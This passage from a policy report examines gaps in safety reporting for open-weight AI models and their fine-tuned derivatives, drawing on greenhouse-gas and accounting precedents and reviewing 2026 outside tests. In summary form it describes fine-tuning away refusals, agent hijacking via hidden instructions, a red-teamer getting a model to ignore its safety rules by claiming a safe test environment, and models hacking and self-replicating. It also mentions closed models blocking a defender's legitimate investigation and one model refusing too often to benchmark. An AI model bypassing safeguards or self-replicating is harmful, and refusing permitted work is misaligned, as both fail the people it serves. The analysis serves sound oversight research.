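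The company also needs to check that the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, because incoherent answers tend to score high. Reading a sample of the answers would be a simple additional check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest writing the safety prompts in the format the model will be used with. A model that answers multiple-choice questions would then be tested on dangerous multiple-choice questions, a format that other researchers have found can bypass refusals.

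Many firms can afford this kind of comparison. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning on a single rented processor. But the comparison shows only whether a modified model is better or worse than its parent on the chosen prompts. Researchers have not agreed on which prompts or judges to use, or on how large a decline should stop a release, so two careful companies could publish results that readers could not compare.

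### What developers disclose about fine-tuning services

A developer has much more control over a model fine-tuned through its own service than over one that customers download. It can inspect the training data, add its own examples and test the result before the customer uses it. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca dataset when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best mixture reduced the share of responses with the worst score from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent. That is a useful improvement, but the figure was 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning.

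There is little public evidence of how well developers' current protections work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) included an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which remained in the July 2026 edition. The late 2025 entries list the models that customers could fine-tune. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI offered three versions of GPT-4.1 and a reasoning model, o4-mini. Google offered five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship that the institute was assessing.

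The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and Google had safety mitigations in place. It recorded none for OpenAI's service, but this is weak evidence that none existed, since OpenAI was already screening customers' training data in 2023. The entries give no test results for customised versions of any of these models, so readers cannot tell whether the protections would prevent the kind of decline that Qi and colleagues found.

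GPT-4.1 had no system card, so customers who fine-tuned it had no full report on the original to compare with their own version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, so it would be useful to know whether Google repeats the relevant tests on versions that customers have trained further.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to a company email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is withdrawing, set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals platform, where customers could test their models. OpenAI directs customers to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

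The closure will reduce the number of new customised versions on OpenAI's servers but may not reduce the number of derivatives overall. Some customers will probably switch to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without anyone else inspecting the data or testing the result.

### How use restrictions disappear

A fine-tuned model automatically inherits the original model's abilities, but any restrictions on the original's use stay visible only if the person who fine-tunes it restates them.

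Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected records of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and their parents. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had ethical restrictions in their licences.

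The share of descendant models that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, where each step is one model derived from another. At that rate, about an eighth would show one after four steps. Developers who merged a restricted model with an unrestricted one gave the result a permissive licence 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parent models had restrictions.

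Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record contained enough evidence to judge a model's licence status. Only 38 per cent of models had enough evidence one step from the original, and only 9 per cent did at seven steps. They call seven steps the governance horizon, the point beyond which at least 80 per cent of models lack sufficient evidence. The loss at the first step seems more important in practice, because far more models are close to an original than seven steps away.

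The study measures what the public can see, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. The study covers only licences, so it doesn't directly show what happens to safety test results. But those results are probably lost at least as often, because they depend on the same voluntary copying from one page to the next and are longer and harder to summarise than a licence name.

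Some developers try to make users notice their usage rules. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable use policy. But the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so someone who has agreed can upload a modified copy elsewhere, and the next user may never see the policy.

Hugging Face could require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model without a stated licence inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. The rule had no effect on the horizon when it covered fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many of those models had no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. This raised the average horizon from 7 steps to about 20 when it covered 75 per cent of the models with missing information,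 though the result varied widely between simulations.

### Tracing a model's origin

Anyone who wants to use the original developer's safety report first has to find out which model a derivative came from. The easiest way is to read the derivative's page, since Hugging Face has a field for the base model and uploaders often mention it in the description. File names can also help, since many quantised copies have standard endings such as "GGUF". An adapter is easier to trace than a full copy, because nobody can use it without knowing which model to attach it to.

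Xu and colleagues built their family tree from these clues. They checked it against GPT-5's judgments on 417 repositories, and the parents it identified had a combined score of 94 per cent for precision and recall. The method was less reliable for models that had no parent, correctly finding none in only 69 per cent of cases. It also depends on what uploaders disclose, so it can't find the parent of a model whose maker has removed the name and rewritten the description.

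An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, and quantisation rounds it, so a close match is strong evidence of a common origin. Merging makes the comparison harder, and distillation can make it useless, because the new model need not share any of the old one's weights. If a company offers a model only as a hosted service, outsiders can't compare its weights and have to look for similarities in the models' answers.

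Casper and colleagues list tracing as an open technical problem for open-weight models. They note that these models are often modified in many stages, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who introduced a fault. Xu and colleagues suggest cryptographic records of a model's ancestry, licence information inside the weights, or a platform-run register. They acknowledge that such methods are at an early stage.

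Knowing the parent model also solves only part of the problem. If a hospital learns that a product is a fine-tuned Llama model, it can look up Meta's tests of the original, but it still needs someone to test the product itself.

### Which derivatives need a report?

A safety report for every derivative would waste effort. Hugging Face had more than two million model repositories in October 2025, many of them from individuals with no budget for testing. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 5.5 per cent of usable models had been built into an app on the site. Many derivatives are experiments, near-duplicates or tools for a narrow task, such as sorting film reviews, and pose little risk.

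A universal requirement might also produce mostly empty reports. About 21.6 per cent of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined had a heading for risks, but the share fell to 2.2 per cent once they excluded sections that were blank or contained only automatic text such as "More information needed". Software had created many of those headings from a template. People required to fill in a form would probably also leave sections blank or add filler text when they had nothing to report.

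Still, low use on Hugging Face is poor evidence that a model is harmless, because the count of apps doesn't include people who download a model and run it privately. Chakraborti and colleagues found that among 789 models on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to document their risks.

Whether one test result can apply to many modified models depends on the kind of modification. Thousands of people may upload 4-bit copies of the same model, and if they all used the same standard method, the original developer could test one copy and publish a result that applies to the rest. Fine-tuning varies much more, so a result for one customer's model is weak evidence about another's.

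The tests a fine-tuned model needs also depend on its use and its parent's abilities. A model that advises patients or talks to children should be tested in those conversations, even if it has few users. If the parent was close to a danger threshold, the fine-tuned model should be tested to see whether the new training pushed it past that threshold, particularly if the training covered biology or hacking. A small model that sorts film reviews needs neither test. The number of users could then determine how thorough the report should be, since a fault in a widely used product harms more people.

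These criteria work only for people who are willing to report. Casper and colleagues note that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The makers of such models are unlikely to publish honest safety reports. A more realistic source of information about this kind of misuse is the tampering evaluation that the original developer runs before releasing the weights.

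## Why does leaving out what has no agreed assessment method create a gap?

Developers could defend many of the omissions described so far by saying that they report on a risk only if there is an agreed method for assessing it. This rule has the benefit of keeping weak numbers out of safety reports. But the systems hardest to assess are often the newest, or the ones people can change most easily, and readers may take silence about them as a sign of low risk. Countries that report greenhouse gas emissions and companies that report possible debts face a similar problem, and under their rules they are generally expected to describe what they can't measure.

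### The case for the rule

An unreliable result can do more harm than a missing one. In the Canadian study of fine-tuning, an automatic judge labelled many one-letter replies harmful, so a company that published those results uncritically would have alarmed its customers over very little. False reassurance is more dangerous. A developer might make only a weak attempt to remove its open-weight model's refusals, fail, and publish a reassuring score. A hospital might then skip a test because of that score.

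Results from different tests are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and the public evidence on ten models, and found no broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to all ten. Developers assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges. Suppose one developer reports that its model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests after one attempt each, and another reports 30 per cent after a hundred attempts. The second model looks worse but is probably much safer. If attempts were independent, the first model would comply with more than 99 per cent of requests after a hundred attempts.

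Developers may also fear that disclosing more will make them look worse than competitors who disclose less. OpenAI took this risk when it showed that its child-safety classifier missed more abusive images of Black children, a flaw that its competitors may share. Under the rule, all developers leave out the same things, so none gains by hiding a result that another publishes.

These are good reasons to be careful with numbers, but a developer can address most of them by describing its test and the attacker it assumed. If it has no figure worth publishing, it can say so. The fear of looking worse is harder to remove, though it should matter less if every developer has to account for the same items.

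If developers strictly left out everything that has no agreed assessment method, they would also have to remove most of the results in most system cards. The lack of a common protocol that Ulurmak and Kurban describe affects hosted models too. They cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers publish such results anyway, usually with caveats, and this is better for readers than leaving them out. A developer that publishes imperfect tests of its hosted model but omits tampering evaluations because nobody has agreed on a method is holding the tampering evaluations to a stricter standard.

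### How readers interpret silence

In theory, silence shouldn't mislead anyone if sellers know how good their products are and can prove it. The seller of the best product will disclose its quality, and buyers will then think less of everyone who stays silent. That gives the seller of the second-best product a reason to disclose too, and so on, until only the worst seller says nothing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for safety reports, readers would assume the worst about every missing test, and developers would hurry to publish.

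In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied disclosure with a simple game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to another. The players with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many receiving players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback.

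Readers of safety reports seldom get such feedback. A hospital, for example, may never learn that a missing test would have revealed a fault in its software. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI, because its senders knew what they were hiding, whereas a developer that skipped a test may know no more than the people reading its report. Some of those readers are also experts who know which tests to look for.

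An agreed rule that lets developers leave out tampering evaluations, whatever the results, would make an omission harder to interpret, even for these experts. A developer with excellent results and one with terrible results could publish identical reports, and a sceptical reader would have no reason to think worse of either.

### Why the omissions are not random

Agreeing on an assessment method takes time, because several groups have to study a risk, try different tests and settle on one. The newest systems and abilities are therefore the least likely to have an agreed test, and reports that leave out whatever lacks one will tend to omit them. If developers left out items at random, the rest of the report would still give a fair picture of the whole, just as a random sample of voters can represent a country, but these omissions are skewed toward what is new.

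It is also easier to agree on how to test something that stays the same. Two laboratories can send the same questions to a hosted model, at least until the developer updates it. With an open-weight model, they would first have to agree on which of the many possible modifications to test. The freedom to change the weights makes the model harder to assess and also lets people remove its refusals, so the rule would leave out this part of the risk because of the same feature that creates it.

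What reports leave out is also becoming more important. Open-weight models had been catching up with the leading closed models, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Some items have no agreed assessment method because hardly anyone needs one. For example, nobody has agreed on how to test a model that sorts invoices for ten employees, and leaving it out of a report does little damage. But to know which omissions matter, readers need at least a rough idea of how large each one could be, and a report that just leaves items out doesn't give them that.

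### Who would build the missing methods

If developers don't have to report a risk until there is an agreed method for assessing it, they have little reason to help create one. The work costs money, and if it succeeded, they would then have to report the risk and the result might be embarrassing. They can also prolong the exemption by objecting to each proposed method, since a method isn't agreed while major developers reject it.

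Some developers will assess a risk even without an agreed method. OpenAI developed its malicious fine-tuning study this way, partly because it had to decide whether to release gpt-oss and could use the results whether or not anyone required it to publish them. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight developer that had reported such a test, so this motive alone doesn't seem strong enough to make such reporting common.

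If developers had to write "not assessed" next to each missing item, their incentives would change. Customers, journalists and regulators could ask about the same item after every new report, and the developer could end the questions only by producing a result or a convincing explanation.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own service and also publishes the weights. In this invented example, the hosted model receives 1,000 harmful requests and complies with 20. Downloaded copies with the safeguards removed receive another 100 harmful requests and comply with 95.

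| Where people send the request | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Copies without safeguards | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Both | 1,100 | 115 | 10.5% |

The developer has an accepted way to test the hosted model but none for the copies, so it follows the rule and reports 2 per cent. That figure is correct for the hosted model, but the overall rate is about five times as high, and 83 per cent of the harmful answers (95 of 115) come from the copies, which the report leaves out.

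If the developer doesn't know the copies' exact rate but has good reason to think it is between 50 and 100 per cent, the copies would give between 50 and 100 harmful answers. The total would then be between 70 and 120 out of 1,100 requests, an overall rate of 6.4 to 10.9 per cent. From this range, a reader can learn that the true figure is at least three times the reported one, which the 2 per cent alone doesn't show.

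The example depends on several assumptions:

- The developer knows how many harmful requests the copies receive. In practice it usually can't, because people run the copies on their own computers.
- Every harmful answer counts equally. An insulting poem and useful advice on a weapon would each add one to the total.
- Complying is as harmful as giving a correct answer. A stripped model may agree to help and then get the chemistry wrong.
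- The answers cause harm that people couldn't have caused otherwise, which ignores the question of marginal risk.

The first assumption matters most. If the copies comply with 95 per cent of harmful requests but could receive anywhere from 10 to 1,000 of them, the overall compliance rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 48.5 per cent. A developer in that position shouldn't publish an overall rate, but it could still publish the two compliance rates separately and state that it doesn't know how many people use the copies.

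In the same example, activity can move to the copies, which nobody reports on. Suppose the developer improves its filters and halves the hosted model's compliance rate to 1 per cent, and frustrated users move 50 of their 1,000 requests to the copies. The hosted model now gives about 10 harmful answers to 950 requests, and the copies give about 143 harmful answers to 150 requests. The reported rate has halved, but the overall rate has risen from 10.5 to 13.8 per cent.

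Users who are refused could probably switch easily, given the thousands of models with disabled safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe. The existence of these models doesn't show that users of hosted services have switched to them after a refusal. The developer's own figures couldn't show it either, because they don't track users who leave for another model. Better filters are still worthwhile, since many people won't bother to look for an alternative.

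### A real exclusion: loss of control

Concordia AI and Z.ai state that their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* does not cover how open release affects loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or systemic risk, a looser term for harm that spreads through a society or economy. They exclude both because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears.

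Leaving out a risk because open release doesn't change it is different from leaving it out because it has no agreed assessment method. The document is a companion to Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's general framework for frontier AI, and is meant to explain what changes when a developer publishes the weights. The general framework can deal with risks that open release doesn't affect. The companion also adopts that framework's red lines, including those for loss of control, so a developer that follows it must still suspend the release of a model that crosses one.

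Treating open-weight safety and loss of control as separate subjects is also common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them under separate headings. Open release may also reduce the danger in some ways. Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that public weights help researchers study how models work and whether they behave as intended.

But the lack of evidence results partly from the lack of methods. The same Singapore document lists assessing models' ability and tendency to undermine human control, and defining clear red lines, as research priorities. If researchers are still working out how to measure the risk in one model, they are unlikely to have good measurements of how open release changes it. *Beyond the Binary* similarly warns about misuse that the absence of widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

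Open release may also make a loss of control harder to reverse. A company that discovers dangerous behaviour in a hosted model can switch it off, unless someone has stolen the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model became public and could run on an unmonitored group of computers, it might be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. A model that could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help could be harder still to shut down. The paper accepts that not every model with these abilities would be dangerous.

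In May 2026, before Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues, reported that several open-weight models could break into test computers and install working copies of themselves. The hosted models tested had no access to their own weights, so they could only copy an open-weight model. The experiment shows that publishing the weights removes one obstacle to self-replication. It doesn't show that a loss of control is likely, because the researchers told the models to hack and replicate and chose easy targets. The paper also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

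Concordia AI and Z.ai's reason is therefore reasonable if they mean that nobody has shown that open release makes a loss of control more likely. It is weaker if it also covers how severe the harm would be, because they stress that developers can't recall open weights and they base their thresholds on both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

The exclusion of systemic risk is less clear. In their discussion of accidents, Concordia AI and Z.ai warn that if many applications depend on a few open models, a single flaw could cause failures in all of them. They add that a fix would reach only the applications whose developers chose to install it. Many people would call this a systemic risk that open release makes worse. They may have had broader effects in mind, such as changes to employment, but they don't say so where they explain the exclusion.

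They explained the omission, which is better than not mentioning it, because readers can see what is missing, why, and what would change the decision. A short entry on loss of control could have gone further by stating that open release removes the option of a central shutdown, that its effect on the probability of losing control is unknown, and that the general red lines still apply. Elsewhere they recommend almost exactly this approach. They note that estimates of the risk left after safeguards are more uncertain for open-weight models, and ask developers to reflect this when reporting those estimates.

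### "Not estimated" in greenhouse gas inventories

Countries in the Paris Agreement on climate change report their emissions in national inventories, which have rows for many sources, such as power stations, cattle and landfill sites. No country has good data for every row. Governments adopted the rules for these inventories, *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) in 2018. A country that has no number for a row must enter a code that gives the reason.

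| Code | Meaning in an inventory | A similar blank in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| NO, not occurring | The activity does not take place in the country | The developer has no fine-tuning service |
| NE, not estimated | The activity may take place, but the country has not estimated its emissions | The developer has not tested versions with the refusals trained away |
| NA, not applicable | The activity takes place but does not emit that gas | The model produces only text, so a test of its images makes no sense |
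| IE, included elsewhere | Another row contains the emissions | The report on a larger model contains the results |
| C, confidential | The figure would reveal confidential information | The developer ran the test, but the result could help an attacker |

In most safety reports, all five would look the same to a reader. The codes take almost no effort to enter and show which blanks are worth asking about.

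A country can write "not estimated" for a source that is too small to matter, but it has to support that claim. The source's likely emissions must be below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year, the limit is 200,000 tonnes. All the sources that it leaves out as insignificant must together stay below 0.1 per cent of the total, or 400,000 tonnes in this case, which prevents many small omissions from adding up to a large one. (The national total here excludes land use and forestry, and developing countries that need flexibility have limits up to twice as high.)

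To justify skipping a careful estimate, the country should make a rough one from approximate data and standard emission factors, meaning typical emissions for a given amount of activity. A developer following the same principle would need at least a quick test or a count of downloads before dismissing its quantised models as unimportant.

Other parts of the rules also discourage convenient gaps:

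- A country that lacks the resources for a recommended method can use a simpler one, but must document why.
- It can use its own method if that suits its circumstances better and is consistent with the international guidelines, as long as it explains the choice.
- It must discuss how uncertain its estimates are and, in most cases, put numbers on the uncertainty.
- Once it has estimated a source, it must keep reporting that source for as long as the emissions continue.

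If companies had a rule like the last requirement, it would have applied to AI21 Labs, which published how much energy its training used in 2024 but not in 2025. Countries should also list the areas where their reporting needs to improve and explain what they plan to do. That gives them a reason to develop better methods, although the outside experts who review the inventories don't review these plans.

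The precedent is weaker for sources that have no method at all. Countries are asked to name a source they leave out of an inventory only if the international guidelines already contain a method for it. They must also report gaps in their methods, but nobody can notice that a source is missing until someone has recognised it as a source.

### Uncertain debts in company accounts

Accountants face a problem closer to AI risk, because they have to report losses that may never happen. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules used in many countries, covers such losses in *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37).

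Suppose customers sue a company over a faulty heater. If the company probably owes them money and can make a reliable estimate, it records the amount on its balance sheet as a provision, a debt of uncertain size or timing. If it probably won't have to pay, or can't make a reliable estimate, it has a contingent liability, which it leaves off the balance sheet but describes in the notes to its accounts. It can omit the case altogether only if the chance of having to pay is remote.

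Under IAS 37, a company should be able to work out a range of possible outcomes in all but "extremely rare cases", so it can seldom claim that an estimate is impossible. The IASB considers estimates an essential part of accounts and holds that using them "does not undermine their reliability". The same reasoning applies to the invented example, where a range of 6.4 to 10.9 per cent was more useful than a blank.

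The company describes the nature of each class of contingent liability and, where practicable, estimates its financial effect and indicates the uncertainty. If the company leaves any of this out as impracticable, it must say so. A narrow exception covers information that would seriously harm the company's position in a dispute, but the company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute, that it is withholding information, and why. A developer that withheld details of a biological test could give readers the same minimum.

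Two other parts of IAS 37 also fit modified models. A company with many similar obligations, such as guarantees on the heaters it sells, must consider them together, because a payment may be unlikely for any one heater but probable for the whole range. Likewise, serious harm could be unlikely from any one derivative of a model but probable across thousands of them. The company also can't combine obligations that are too different, such as ordinary guarantees and lawsuits, in a single statement. By that logic, a developer shouldn't use one compliance rate to describe both its filtered service and its downloadable weights.

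The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, reviewed how companies disclose provisions and contingencies in practice. It found many good examples, but most companies explained these items in a brief paragraph and could have given more figures on contingent liabilities. A duty to mention an unmeasured risk can easily produce a vague sentence, much like the general disclaimers on many model cards.

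### Where the comparison fails

Emissions and debts have common units, so a country can compare a small factory's emissions with its national total in tonnes, and a company can compare the cost of a lawsuit with its profits in dollars. AI risks have no common unit, and nobody can add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of bad medical advice. AI safety reporting therefore has no equivalent of the 0.05 per cent limit, and when a developer calls an omission insignificant, others can't easily check that judgment.

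Countries and companies also know more about what they are reporting than AI developers do. A company usually knows who is suing it, but a developer may never hear of a derivative made from its model. IAS 37 covers only obligations that arise from past events, so copying it literally would leave out most of the harm from an open-weight model, which would come from what other people do later.

Both systems also put some outside pressure on those who report, because technical experts review national inventories and auditors check the accounts of most large companies. But a developer that publishes a safety report voluntarily could write "not estimated" in every difficult row for years, and no one could require more. It might also publish a range too wide to be useful, or choose a narrow one that makes the model look safe.

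Secrecy is also a more serious concern for AI safety results than for estimates of methane from landfill sites, because some safety results could help an attacker. Even when a result could help an attacker, a developer can usually disclose whether it ran the test.

Because of these differences, a developer can't copy the numerical limits, but it can still name each missing item and give the reason, which is the simplest part of both systems. This doesn't require a common unit or an agreed test, and readers can use the information to decide what to ask for next.

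## Can outside testers fill the gap?

Outside testers can fill part of the gap. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it, and several organisations did so in 2026, often measuring things the developer had not reported. But most of their results came after the weights were public, and the main government tests left the models' trained refusals in place, although an attacker could remove them.

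### The argument for openness

Supporters of open release have a good argument that a missing report should do less damage when a model's weights are public. Outsiders can download the model and, for example, test its hacking ability themselves. With a hosted model, they can test only the service the developer offers, usually with the filters on.

Much of the research on tampering depends on access to model weights. All 21 models in TamperBench and all ten in the Safety Gap Toolkit study were open-weight. Bowen and colleagues, who studied closed models, had to rely on indirect estimates. Some research by the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also requires weights.

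Many technology companies made a broader version of this argument in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter to American policymakers. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The number later passed 70 and was above 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft figures in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

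The letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, 2026). They say open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

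The long list of signatories is weak evidence that the argument is right, because many would benefit commercially from wider use of open models. Nvidia, for example, makes such models and sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has the opposite interest, because his company sells access to closed models. He replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

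When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Access to open-weight models is a real benefit for defenders, but this case does not show that outside testing can replace a developer's safety report. Whether it can depends on which tests people run.

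### The main tests of 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a Z.ai model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AISI compared two Chinese models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the two bodies worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes SaferAI's findings.

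| Tests | How the testers ran the open-weight model | Safeguards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison | Downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers | Trained refusals on, no filters added | Report dated 22 days after GLM-5.2's release |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Did not use the developers' own services | Trained refusals on | The month after GLM-5.2's release |
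| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Presumably through a hosted service, because the weights were not yet public | Kimi K3's own safeguards on | Four days before the weights were due |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2, in The Next Web | Not stated | Not stated | After release |

Outside testers can add a lot to a developer's own reporting. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards and agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while doing a task. Z.ai had reported no results on any of the three. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 71 per cent. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score at 32 per cent,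 based on a subset of the puzzles.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without openly stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did.

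CAISI could also check the developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's benchmark scores, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. A private test is useful because a model can't have seen the answers during training.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on larger simulated networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI had previously found that open-weight models released from January to September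 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

This gives readers the kind of comparison a developer would need to estimate marginal risk, at least for hacking. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they lack active defenders. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

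The joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 covered less because the way the model was hosted meant the institutes could run only some of their tests. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had reported about 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark earlier in July, so small differences between reports deserve little weight. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

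SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that it refused most malicious requests, but the two groups may have worded their requests differently. SaferAI's tasks could have resembled CAISI's attack-building tasks, which GLM-5.2 also never refused. Either result alone could easily mislead a reader about how the model behaves.

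Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI avoided that problem by testing non-public versions of the leading American models with their filters switched off. This supports the openness argument, because an independent group can test an open-weight model without permission but may need a closed developer's help to measure what its model can do.

### Testing the model as shipped

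CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 but did not test any version with its trained refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they measure only what someone can achieve by changing the prompt. AISI likewise did no more than retry the few tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused.

This choice probably made little difference for hacking, because the models rarely refused the tasks, but it matters more for biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. A confident, detailed but wrong answer about a virus would therefore score as badly as a correct one. CAISI's results also don't show what GLM-5.2 could do if someone trained it on specialist biological data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

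Anyone can run a tampering evaluation once a model's weights are public, which is the best reason to think outsiders could make up for what a developer doesn't report. But someone still has to pay for the test, find suitable data and decide how much of the result is safe to publish.

Independent work on safety is also less common than work on capabilities. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent, claims that such studies of open-weight models "barely exist". That is a little too strong, since CAISI tested the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in the same month. But outside testers focus mostly on the handful of models near the top of the rankings, and they may never look at a model that only hospitals in one country use.

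### Results that arrive too late

Outside testers can work quickly, but tests done after a release come too late to affect it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had both tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release on 16 June 2026.

The next model, GLM-5.3, shows the problem more clearly. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to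 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers have reason to be careful with that comparison. But the weights are public, so a sceptic can try the same techniques on GLM-5.3. The results can also help defenders decide what to protect first, but they came too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

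Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July, and the two institutes published their findings on 23 July, before the weights were available. Developers could make such early testing more useful by giving testers more time and the access they need. But the institutes could only warn people about what they had found, because they had no power to make a Chinese company delay releasing the weights.

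Outside testers also can't fix the faults they find. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safety rules, mainly by changing the instructions it runs under and telling it that it was in a safe test environment. Mindgard says the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. The company told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case.

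### Information that only the developer has

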